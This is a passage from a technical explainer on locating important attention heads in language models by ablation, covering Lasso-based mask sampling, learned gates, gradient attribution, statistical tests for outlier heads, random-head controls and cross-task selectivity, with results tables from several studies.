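The obvious explanation is that removing A lowers the score by 30 points and removing any other head has no effect. But the figures also fit if removing B and removing E each lower the score by 30 points, while removing F raises it by 30. The absolute effects add up to 30 in the first explanation and 90 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. This took four evaluations, whereas removing each head separately would have taken six.

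For GSM8K on Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 masks that each removed 2% of the model's 1,024 heads. That is about 20 heads per mask and 2,048 removals in all, an average of two per head. With purely random masks, about 136 heads would never be removed, since each has a $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, chance of being left out of all 100. Those heads would receive an effect of zero however important they were. The paper's preferred version balances the masks so that every head appears about equally often.

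### The two assumptions behind the method

The first assumption is sparsity, that only a few heads matter for the task. If $k$ of $N$ heads matter, the number of masks needed in theory grows roughly as $k \log(N/k)$. For 5 heads out of 1,024, that is about 27 masks, up to a constant factor. If hundreds of heads each contributed modestly, the advantage over a full scan would shrink or disappear.

The other assumption is additivity, which means that the damage from removing several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from removing each one. Bair and colleagues claim this only for the few heads that matter, and treat any interaction between heads as noise. The assumption clearly fails when accuracy has little room left to fall. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing any one of certain heads brings GSM8K accuracy close to zero, so a mask that includes one of them gives no information about the other 19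 or so heads it removes. Masks that remove too many heads cause the same problem, which is why the paper recommends starting with 1%, 2% or 5% of heads.

The effects of smaller components also seem less likely to add up. Mishra tested 50 groups of 100 neurons from the MLP layers of the distilled 1.5B model. The effects of removing each neuron alone added up to a fall in loss in every group, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them. This doesn't show that the effects of heads fail to add up, since heads are much larger than neurons, but it is a reason to check.

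As one such check, Bair and colleagues compared their method with ProxySPEX, a related technique that also estimates interactions between heads. Their simpler method used 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads and found five mathematics heads. Ablating these did about as much damage as ablating the five that ProxySPEX found with 500 evaluations over only 96 heads. Modelling the interactions gave no visible advantage here, although the original ProxySPEX work used 5,000 evaluations for a search of that size.

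The count of 100 evaluations also leaves out the search for good settings. The paper suggests trying 100, 200 and 300 masks, each at three removal rates. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the full scan. The method therefore saves time mainly when the researcher already knows roughly which settings work, or when the model has many more heads.

### How well the method recovers the full scan

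Bair and colleagues took the ranking from the full scan on GSM8K as the truth and measured recall. Recall for the top five, for instance, is the share of the full scan's five leading heads that are also among the five leading heads from the Lasso. The figures are averages over three seeds:

| Masks | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
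| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

These values are low but well above chance, since a random choice of ten heads would recover about 1% of the top ten. The paper attributes the low recall to the small number of heads that matter. L16H21 and L15H13 account for most of the loss in mathematics performance, and the heads ranked below them have such small effects that their order is largely noise.

The full scans support this explanation. When Bair and colleagues scanned the same model with arithmetic questions instead of GSM8K, L15H13 and L16H21 were again the top two heads, but the other three were all different.

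That doesn't explain a recall of only 0.50 for the top two, where the effects are large. One listed run with 100 masks returned L15H13, L16H2, L12H12, L16H21 and L13H18, in that order. It found both important heads, L15H13 and L16H21, but ranked L16H21 fourth, so it would score 0.50 for the top two. Each head is tested twice, so an unimportant head that happens to share a mask with L16H21 can be assigned part of its effect. L16H2 and L12H12 may have ranked high for this reason, since neither was in the top five of the full scan or the greedy search.

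This is why the paper keeps five heads even though fewer are expected to matter. On average, ablating the five heads found with 100 masks did somewhat less damage than ablating the five from the full scan, and with 300 masks the difference disappeared. The paper's comparison of methods shows a favourable run, in which 100 masks did as well as the full scan. The method is good at finding a few very important heads, but it doesn't reliably estimate the effect of each of the others.

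### Learning a gate for every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, replace the scan with training. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1 and adjust all the gates together to reduce the loss on a task. Voita and colleagues also used gates in 2019, but they continued to train the translation model itself. Nam and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged, so they learn only 1,024 numbers for a model with 1,024 heads, which takes minutes.

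If a head is useful for the task, training pushes its gate towards 1. If the head makes predictions worse, the gate moves towards 0. But if the head does nothing, its gate could end up anywhere, so an open gate doesn't prove that the head is useful. To resolve this, Nam and colleagues add a second term to the quantity they minimise:

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \log\frac{G_{l,h}}{1-G_{l,h}}$$

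The first term is the loss on the target text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The second pushes every gate towards 1 when $\lambda$ is positive and towards 0 when it is negative, and the program limits its size so that the first term dominates. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. Starting from those values, they fit the gates once with a positive $\lambda$, giving $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$, giving $G^-$.

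| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Expected result of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

A facilitating head's gate stays open even under pressure to close, and an interfering head's gate stays closed even under pressure to open. An irrelevant head's gate opens or closes depending on the pressure. Nam and colleagues tested these labels by switching heads on and off in order of their scores, and the probability of the correct text changed in the expected direction for each group.

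The gates can reveal a head that a full scan misses because another head does the same job. The scan gives both heads an effect near zero. Training that favors closed gates can close one of the two gates but not both, and the head whose gate stays open counts as facilitating. Which head that is may differ from run to run.

Something like this seems to happen often. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each task, and the labels varied greatly. These are the shares of heads in Llama 3.1 8B with a facilitation score of at least 0.5:

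| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

For syntax, more than two thirds of the heads were useful in at least one fit, but hardly any were useful in all of them. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains many overlapping sets of heads and that each set can do the task, so a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

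A gate measures whether a head is worth keeping, not how much damage removing it would do. The mathematics figure, a quarter of the model's 1,024 heads or about 260, can therefore be consistent with the finding that two heads matter far more than the rest. A head that slightly improves the prediction can have its gate fully open, just like L16H21. The tests also differ. Nam and colleagues scored every token of written solutions with the base version of the model, while Bair and colleagues measured accuracy with the version trained to follow instructions. Gates are useful for mapping all the heads that take part in a task, but a researcher looking for outliers still has to remove the candidates and measure the damage.

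### Scores from a single pass

The cheapest methods give every head a score from one run of the model, without removing anything. One such score is the logit contribution. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the vectors that the model uses to calculate the logits of the right and wrong answers, the contribution of head $h$ at the final position is

$$\Delta_h = (u_a - u_b) \cdot o^h.$$

A head's logit contribution measures how strongly its own output favours the right answer over the wrong one, apart from the rescaling before the last step. For heads in the last layer, this is close to their full effect, since only an MLP follows. For earlier heads, it leaves out everything that later layers do with the output. In the "Nadia Okafor" example, the head that marks "Okafor" as following "Nadia" writes to the position of "Okafor", not to the position where the model makes its prediction. The head's logit contribution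 at the prediction position is therefore zero, even though the prediction fails without it.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tested a score of this kind on a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text that tries to hijack a language model's instructions. They multiplied each head's logit contribution by an estimate of how much the head adds to the residual stream, then removed the six top-ranked heads. When they ranked heads by importance in correctly detected attacks, this lowered F1, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, by 0.014, compared with 0.009 when they ranked by logit contribution alone. When they used correctly accepted harmless texts instead, the combined score gave a drop of 0.009 and the logit contribution alone gave 0.015. These effects are all small, and the test did not include random heads for comparison, so it gives little support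 to either score. Bouger and colleagues also point out that intermediate layers represent information differently from the last layer, so reading their outputs with the final vectors is less accurate.

Gradients also capture the indirect routes. One backward pass gives how the score would respond to a very small change in each head's output, and multiplying that by the actual change gives an estimate of the full effect. Michel and colleagues used a version of this to rank heads in 2019. The technique is called attribution patching when the replacement is the head's output on a contrasting input.

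The estimate assumes that the response grows in a straight line from a slight change to a complete replacement, which is often untrue. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways the estimate can miss important components. One is saturation. If a head gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, a slight change to its query hardly alters its attention weights, although a large change could redirect the attention entirely. The other is cancellation, where a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers have opposite signs and add up to nearly zero. A small error in estimating either effect can then make an important component look unimportant.

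The errors in the estimates can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured effects.

Some of these errors are predictable. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured the exact effects of some heads on a few prompts, calculated the gradient's error for each head, and applied the same correction to the head's average effect on new prompts. For prompts that ask the model to complete a fact, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But when Qwen2.5-7B had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to, the correction increased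 the error by 52%. The exact measurements also take extra computation, which the method makes up for only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a study with fewer prompts, it is better to use that computation to check the highest-ranked heads directly.

Saha Roy used gradients only to choose which heads to remove. At each decision, one backward pass ranked all 1,600 heads, and Saha Roy then measured the exact effect of ablating the top 40, plus 16 others that had ranked highest across decisions so far. This reduces the number of removals from 1,600 to at most 56, but a head whose effect the gradient badly underestimates may never be tested exactly. Checking whether a candidate stands out from its layer also requires exact effects for the layer's other heads, which takes 31 more evaluations in Llama 3.1 8B.

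## Deciding whether one head is an outlier in its layer

If removing a head lowers a model's accuracy by 40 points, the head is an outlier when removing each of the other heads in its layer lowers accuracy by a point or two, but not when it lowers accuracy by 35. A good starting point is to plot the effect of removing each head in the layer, then each head in the model. Both plots help because in some layers nearly every head matters, and the top head of an unimportant layer may matter less than dozens of heads elsewhere.

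### Measuring the gap

Suppose a layer has eight heads, and removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 40, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. The simplest measure is the ratio of the largest effect to the second largest, here 40 / 5 = 8. Another is the top head's share of the sum of the positive effects, here 40 of 49 points, or 82%.

A robust z-score compares the head with the typical head in its layer:

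$$z_h = \frac{E_h - \mathrm{med}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

In this formula, med is the median effect in the layer, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the effects from med. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the effects follow a bell curve. In the example, med is 1 and MAD is 1.5, so the top head scores 39 / 2.22 = 17.5. An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and the standard deviation, gives only 2.4. The top head's effect also increases the standard deviation, so in a layer of eight heads the ordinary score can't exceed 2.5, however large that effect is.

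Researchers can also repeat the scan on fresh questions and see whether the same head comes first.

Each of these measures can mislead. The ratio compares the top head only with the second. If removing either of two heads lowers the score by 40 points, the ratio is 1, even though both have far larger effects than the other six. If the second head's effect is close to zero, the ratio can be enormous. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, the top head's effect on the loss of the answer tokens was 113 times the second head's in the smaller distilled model and 6,539 times in the larger one, but that loss was already close to zero. The top head's share has the same weakness, and it also falls as models grow, because many tiny effects add up.

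The robust z-score uses the spread of the other heads' effects as its unit, so if those effects are nearly identical, a trivial difference gets a high score. When accuracy changes only in whole points, more than half of the heads may tie, which makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) zero and the score undefined. A stable ranking across different sets of questions rules out a lucky choice of questions, but a head can rank first every time by a tiny margin. The raw effects therefore belong next to any of these figures.

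The result also depends on whether a researcher compares a head with zero or with the other heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) measured connections between heads from the model's weights and applied the robust z-score to them. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, 47% of head pairs had a connection significantly stronger than randomly oriented weights would produce. When Wang compared each connection with others of the same kind, only 1,051 of 28,512, or 3.7%, stood out. Similarly, hundreds of heads may have effects that differ from zero without any of them being an outlier.

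Wang also corrected for the number of comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which sorts the $m$ p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,k/m$. It selects the candidates with the $k$ smallest p-values, and on average no more than 5% of the selections should be false. The same procedure works for ablation effects, but its p-values rely on the assumption that the harmless heads' effects follow a bell curve, which one can check with a plot.

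### How large an effect chance can produce

Removing a head that has nothing to do with a task can still change some answers. A slight shift in probability may change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the written solution then differs.

Suppose removing a harmless head flips 10 of 100 answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each flip changes accuracy by one point, and the variances add, so the change in accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 points.

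That figure applies to a head chosen in advance, whereas a full scan picks out the largest of many effects. The chance that all ten flips go from right to wrong is 1 in $2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so even if ablating any of them were harmless, on average one would still appear to lower accuracy by 10 points. Letting the number of flips vary around ten barely changes this. The largest of 1,024 values from a bell curve is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is 10.3 points here.

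More questions reduce the error. This table assumes that 10% of answers flip:

| Questions | Standard deviation | Expected largest of 32 harmless heads | Expected largest of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

If 30% of answers flip, which is plausible when the model writes long solutions, every figure is about 1.7 times as large.

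The calculation treats the heads as independent, but their effects are all measured on the same questions and against the same intact run. If the intact model happened to get most of its borderline questions right, nearly every ablation will seem harmful. Subtracting the layer's median effect, as the robust z-score does, removes this shared shift.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) mean-ablated each head in turn and measured how often the model took a shortcut based on names after the names had changed places. The largest effect was 8.8 points, or seven of the 80 items. If 10% of answers flip, the largest effect among 320 harmless heads would be about 10 points on a test of that size, and the model has at least that many heads. So the 8.8 points alone are no evidence of an outlier. The model's preference in logits, a continuous score, also gives no evidence of one. Removing any one of 21 heads changed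 it by more than one logit, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the total positive effect.

### Retesting the top heads

The head at the top of a scan usually ranks first partly by chance. Testing it on new questions gives a new chance error, which averages zero. Suppose ablating a head with no true effect seemed to lower the score by 10 points in the scan. On a new set of 100 questions, its measured effect should be about 0, give or take 3.2. A head with a true effect of 6 points that measured 14 in the scan should fall back to about 6, and a head with a true effect of 40 points will still measure about 40.

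The retest can use more questions because it covers fewer heads. Testing the top ten heads on 1,000 new questions takes 10,000 solutions, plus 1,000 for the intact model, compared with 102,400 for the original scan. The standard deviation falls to 1 point, so the largest score among ten harmless heads should be only about 1.5 points. Researchers should report the new score alone, since averaging it with the old one would bring back some of the luck that helped put the head in the top ten.

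Bair and colleagues do something similar in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They choose mathematics and coding heads using samples of 100 problems, then report the final damage on the full datasets. But a retest can't recover heads that chance kept out of the top ten. A head with a true effect of 6 points could easily show none in the first scan.

### Random heads for comparison

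Retesting checks whether a head's large effect was due to chance, but even a repeatable effect may be ordinary for heads in that part of the model. To find out, researchers remove other heads and compare the damage.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) illustrates why ablations should be compared with the removal of random heads. Its model has 1,920 heads and solved 64.1% of a set of mathematics problems, with a 95% interval from 56.0% to 72.1%. Removing 128 random heads made no significant difference, and neither did removing 128 "receiver heads", a type that the paper links to reasoning. Removing 512 receiver heads cut accuracy to 28%, but removing 512 random heads also did great damage. Among the answers that the model finished, accuracy was 29% without the receiver heads and 39% without the random ones. That difference is significant, but most of the fall from 64% would have happened with 512 random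 heads.

Random heads make a fairer comparison when they come from the same layers as the heads under test, because some layers are more fragile than others. When Wang froze the outputs of 30 heads in GPT-2 at their averages, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy a repeated sequence. The median loss was 1.9% for five random sets of 30 with the same number of heads in each layer as the original set. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) draws random heads from one chosen layer at a time to measure each layer's fragility directly.

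Sometimes the controls show that a test is useless. When Wang deleted two random directions from the residual stream of GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, copying ability fell by 60% to 98%. Deleting two chosen directions could not have had a clearly larger effect, so Wang left the model out of the comparison.

A layer has few enough heads that researchers can remove each one in turn, using the same replacement and the same questions. When testing a single head, they therefore often don't need to choose comparison heads at random.

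### A clear outlier in GPT-2

Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, looked for heads in GPT-2 that help it judge whether a noun suits a verb, as "plate" suits "shatter" but "letter" does not. Ryu removed such heads one after another by setting their output to zero. The model's sensitivity to plausibility dropped sharply when L0H10 was removed, even though this head had not been especially good at attending to the plausible noun.

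Ryu then removed each of the model's 144 heads separately and measured how well the model predicted a short story by Hans Christian Andersen. The paper gives a "perplexity" of 5.47 for the intact model and 7.27 without L0H10, but its formula averages base-2 logarithms without exponentiating, so these numbers are bits per token. Converted to perplexity, they are about 44 and 154. Without L0H10, the model gave each correct token, on average, less than a third of its former probability.

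The change was below 0.1 bit for 95% of the heads and 1.80 bits for L0H10. L0H10's robust z-score is therefore roughly 12 or more, whatever the exact values for the other heads. In the sentences about plausibility, removing L0H10 made the verb 2.79 bits harder to predict on average, compared with 1.89 bits for removing 18 random heads together.

L0H10 is therefore an outlier in the whole model, and its effect is much too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that L0H10 is an outlier in its own layer, because Ryu shows the other heads' effects only as a histogram. The 5% of heads that changed the score by more than 0.1 bit could include several others from layer 0. The test also used a single story of 41 sentences. Its only method was zero ablation, so the head may just supply a constant that later layers need.

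### A collapse with too few controls

The effects were much larger in Mishra's two distilled reasoning models. In each, Mishra removed the scan's top-ranked head and tested the model on 500 new GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6% in the 1.5B model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7B model, drops too large to be due to chance.

The comparison is the weak part. Mishra removed three random heads from the early layers of each model, one at a time:

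| Model | Loss without the top head | Loss without each random early head |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 57.8 points | −0.4, 3.2 and −4.6 |
| Distilled 7B | 67.4 points | 1.2, −1.8 and 45.4 |

In the 7B model, ablating one of the three random heads lowered performance by 45 points, so that head was close to essential even though it had almost no effect on the answer-token score. Ablating the top head did only about 1.5 times as much damage. The top head's effect on the answer-token score, however, was at least 6,539 times the random head's, because it led even the runner-up by that factor.

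Three draws give only a very rough estimate of how common such heads are. Finding one destructive head out of three is consistent with about 1% to 91% of early heads being destructive, at 95% confidence. Finding none out of three, as in the 1.5B model, is consistent with up to 63% being destructive.

Mishra seems right to draw no conclusion from the experiment. The results show that both models depend heavily on the top head, but not that it is an outlier. They also don't show whether the models lost the ability to reason or just failed to produce readable answers. Mishra calls for testing 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers and counting the readable answers. Testing every head in the top head's layer would be better still and would take little more work, since it needs 11 further removals in the 1.5B model and 27 in the 7B model.

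### A "dominant" head in a layer where every head matters

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) trained a small transformer with four layers of four heads. The model sees a string with $K$ possible answers, followed by a selector that determines which one is right. Early in training, the model ignores the selector and guesses among the $K$ answers. Later, it learns to use the selector fairly suddenly. Sahasrabudhe zero-ablated every head during this change and identified L0H3 as the critical head for reading the selector.

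The table gives the rise in loss, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and the measures calculated from it:

| | $K = 10$ | $K = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| L0H3 | 1.41 | 1.72 |
| Other three heads in layer 0 | 1.27 to 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.07 |
| Ratio of first to second | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| L0H3's share of the layer's total | 27% | 35% |
| Robust z-score | 5.4 | 22 |

With $K = 10$, L0H3 is not an outlier. Ablating it does 8% more damage than ablating the next head, and its share of the total damage is barely above the 25% it would have if all four heads were equal. Its z-score of 5.4 is misleadingly high because the other three effects happen to lie within 0.03 nats of each other. With $K = 20$, L0H3 stands out somewhat, but ablating any of the other heads still does considerable damage. Both results appear to come from a single training run.

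The difference between layers is much larger. Removing a head from layer 1 raised the loss by only 0.1 to 0.14 nats, about a tenth as much as removing one from layer 0. By the end of training, L0H3's lead with $K = 20$ had shrunk from 61% to 2%, while its lead with $K = 10$ was still 8%.

The final losses also raise doubts about what the ablation measures. With $K = 10$, a model that ignored the selector would have a loss of $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. Zeroing any head of layer 0 in the finished model raised its loss by at least 3.13 nats, so the damaged model did worse than one that ignored the selector. The zeros must have disrupted more than the model's use of the selector. Sahasrabudhe notes that they give later layers unusual inputs and recommends mean ablation as a follow-up.

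### Does grouped-query attention concentrate the damage?

A model's design may affect how likely it is to have outlier heads. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouped-query attention concentrates a task in far fewer heads. The study compares three Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. It ranks the heads for each task and counts how many it has to remove, in order, to cause 80% damage:

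| Model | Working out who received something | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The first task uses sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. In the last column, the facts are the same for all models in a family.

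The striking difference between the two families is hard to interpret because they don't seem to use the same unit. Venkatesh explains that removing one shared set of keys and values disables every head that uses it, which is six or seven heads at once in these Qwen models. The rankings fit this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, heads 0 to 5 of each layer form one group and heads 6 to 11 form the other. The top five heads on the first task are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, and they probably tied because the program removed them together.

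Counting individual heads changes the result. The first task requires removing six or seven heads in the Qwen models, more than in the Pythia models. For repeated sequences, six groups in Qwen2.5-7B could contain up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Only factual recall still shows a clear gap, with seven heads in the largest Qwen model and 93 in the largest Pythia model.

Even that gap is hard to interpret. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial group makes up a quarter or half of layer 0, and removing it may simply impair the model's processing of any text. As a control on the first task, Venkatesh removed random heads from the middle layers, which did no harm, but another group from layer 0 would have been a closer match. The count for Pythia-6.9B also depends heavily on which facts are tested, falling from 93 to 4 when the test covers all the facts this model can recall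 instead of only those all three Pythia models can recall. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's results table reports that one removal is needed, but its text reports eight.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and methods. These differences could matter a good deal. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) applied one search method to three models of about a billion parameters from different training pipelines and found that the heads responsible for a task differed from model to model.

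The evidence therefore supports only the claim that removing a shared set of keys and values can do great damage because several heads depend on it. It doesn't show that single heads are more often outliers in models whose heads share keys and values. Removing one head's output, as Mishra's experiments did, leaves the shared keys and values intact, and L0H10 stands out in GPT-2, where heads don't share them. Venkatesh proposes training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. To settle the question about single heads, the experiment would also have to remove the same number of heads from each model.

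## Testing an outlier head on several kinds of task

A head that stands out from its layer on one test may matter only for that kind of task, or for nearly everything the model does. To find out, a researcher removes the same head and tests the model on other kinds of task.

### A table of heads and task families

The results fit in a table with a row for each head and a column for each task family. Each cell holds the single-head effect, in this case for three invented heads and in percentage points:

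| Head | Arithmetic | Code | Knowledge | Selectivity for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 1 | 38 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 12 | −1 | −3 | 13 |

Selectivity is the damage to the target family minus the largest damage to any other. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, writes it as

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h),$$

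where $\Delta_f(h)$ is the damage to family $f$ from removing head $h$. Removing head B hurts arithmetic most, but it hurts code almost as much, so B is not an arithmetic head. Head C's selectivity is higher than its damage because the model does slightly better on the other families without it.

Such improvements can be real. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that removing a few well-chosen heads can significantly improve a model on a given task. It also proves that removing a head can help one task and harm another even after training has reached the best joint result. Suppose a head lowers the loss on one task by 3 units and raises it on another by 1. Training on both tasks keeps the head, although the model would do better on the second task without it.

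Raw percentage points can mislead when the tests differ in difficulty. A model that scores 33% can't lose 40 points, and guessing on a four-option test still earns 25%. Dividing the damage by the model's margin over guessing puts the columns on one scale:

$$D_T(h) = \frac{S_T(M) - S_T(M \setminus \{h\})}{S_T(M) - c_T}$$

Here $c_T$ is the score from guessing, and a value of 1 means the model does no better than that.

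Chance errors also make a head seem less selective than it is, since the largest of several noisy effects tends to be above zero. If a head matters only for its target, and the measured effects on five other families each have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the largest of the five will average 3.7 points, and the head's selectivity will be understated by that amount.

The rows of such a table can also be groups of heads. *Focusing on Language* (2025) picks the top 2% of heads for each language, leaves out heads that matter for languages in general, and records how much disabling each group raises perplexity on every language.

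### Four abilities in six models

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* tests four abilities in three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models, all with 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained to follow instructions. Bair and colleagues measured mathematics with GSM8K and code with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They measured swearing with 12 requests for swear words, comparing the number of profanities with the intact model's count. They wrote 113 prompts to test rhyming.

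They looked for five heads per ability with the Lasso method and set all five to zero together. The table gives the points lost, with the standard deviation over three seeds:

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 32.7 ± 7.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 18.3 ± 4.5 |
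| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 27.7 ± 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 30.1 ± 10.7 |

To check for wider damage, they averaged the scores on four general benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). The average never fell by more than 3.7 points.

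How much of the damage comes from a single head varies greatly between abilities. In one run on Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues removed the heads cumulatively, in the order the Lasso had ranked them:

| Test | Intact score | Loss without the first head | Loss without all five | General loss without the first head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 28.1 | 48.4 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | 58.4 | 1.4 | 16.0 | 0.1 |
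| Swearing | 100 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 0.2 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 18.6 | 34.5 | 0.2 |

Swearing depends almost entirely on L11H2, which all four of the paper's search methods ranked first. The methods also agreed on L0H29 for rhyming. The swearing score could be misleading, because one of the prompts asks which swear words a parent should keep from a son, and a model that refused to answer would score the same as one that no longer knew the words.

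The first mathematics head appears to be L15H13. The full scan ranked L16H21 higher, but removing both heads lowers the score by only 35 points, far less than twice the 28.1-point drop from removing one. That makes sense if each head supplies one of the two numbers in a calculation, because losing either number is enough to spoil the answer.

For code, removing only the top-ranked head does almost no damage (1.4 points). The Lasso ranked L15H24 first in that run, but the full scan ranked L24H31 first, so this figure may understate the effect of the most important code head.

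### Random heads and other datasets

Bair and colleagues also removed five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K accuracy fell by 6.0 ± 5.8 points (mean ± standard deviation), MBPP fell by 1.2 ± 2.3, and arithmetic rose by 0.9 ± 3.9. The 28.1-point loss from removing one mathematics head is well outside that range. The four general benchmarks fell by an average of 1.1 points, about as much as when the five mathematics heads were removed, so the mathematics heads matter no more than random heads for those benchmarks. The random heads did not have to come from the same layers as the mathematics heads, so this control is looser than a comparison within each layer.

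If a head matters for a whole family of tasks, removing it should lower accuracy on more than one dataset in that family. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing heads found with arithmetic questions lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Removing heads found with MBPP lowered accuracy on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, by 15.9 points.

The result was different for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Removing its GSM8K heads cut its GSM8K accuracy from 32.9% to 10.1% but barely changed its arithmetic accuracy, which went from 51.7% to 49.7%. Those heads help with something in GSM8K's word problems rather than with mathematics in general.

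### How specific the task-specific heads are

Before reporting these results, Bair and colleagues excluded heads that repeatedly turned up for several tasks. This is reasonable for studying specialised heads, but it makes the remaining heads look more task-specific as a group than the heads from an unfiltered search would.

The general benchmarks are also an incomplete check. The paper's per-dataset results give no figures for the mathematics heads on code, swearing or rhyming. In Qwen2.5 7B, one head, L0H25, is on both the mathematics and rhyming lists, which suggests that it contributes to more than one ability.

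Averaging can hide damage too. Removing Qwen2.5 7B's five code heads lowered its general average by only 3.7 points, but its HellaSwag score fell from 80.4% to 71.3%. Removing its rhyming heads instead lowered the HellaSwag score to 70.5%. Selectivity would include each of these losses in full, because it subtracts the largest damage instead of the average.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that abilities are more localised in larger models. The losses in points give this some support in the Llama family, but larger models also start with higher scores. On GSM8K, removing five heads lowered the Llama models' scores by 69% at 1B, 62% at 3B and 52% at 8B. The Qwen models show no steady trend, with losses of 50%, 73% and 51% from smallest to largest. Five heads are a bigger fraction of a small model, which complicates the comparison, but these figures don't establish that localisation grows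 with size.

### Universal heads

Bair and colleagues call the heads they filtered out universal heads and removed each of them separately. These are the points lost in Llama 3.1 8B, where a negative number means the score rose:

| Test | Intact score | L0H31 | L1H29 | L1H31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 9.1 | 77.3 | 77.2 |
| Arithmetic | 85.3 | 2.6 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| MBPP | 58.4 | 25.6 | 58.4 | 13.6 |
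| HumanEval | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 32.4 | 49.3 | 47.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.2 | 3.5 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 4.4 | 44.8 | 0.2 |
| Swearing | 100 | 12.5 | 0.3 | 16.7 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

On the scale that allows for guessing, removing L1H29 causes damage close to 1 on both mathematics and MMLU. The raw loss is much larger on mathematics (77.3 points) than on MMLU (44.8 points), but MMLU questions have four options, and the 23.2% accuracy that remains is no better than guessing.

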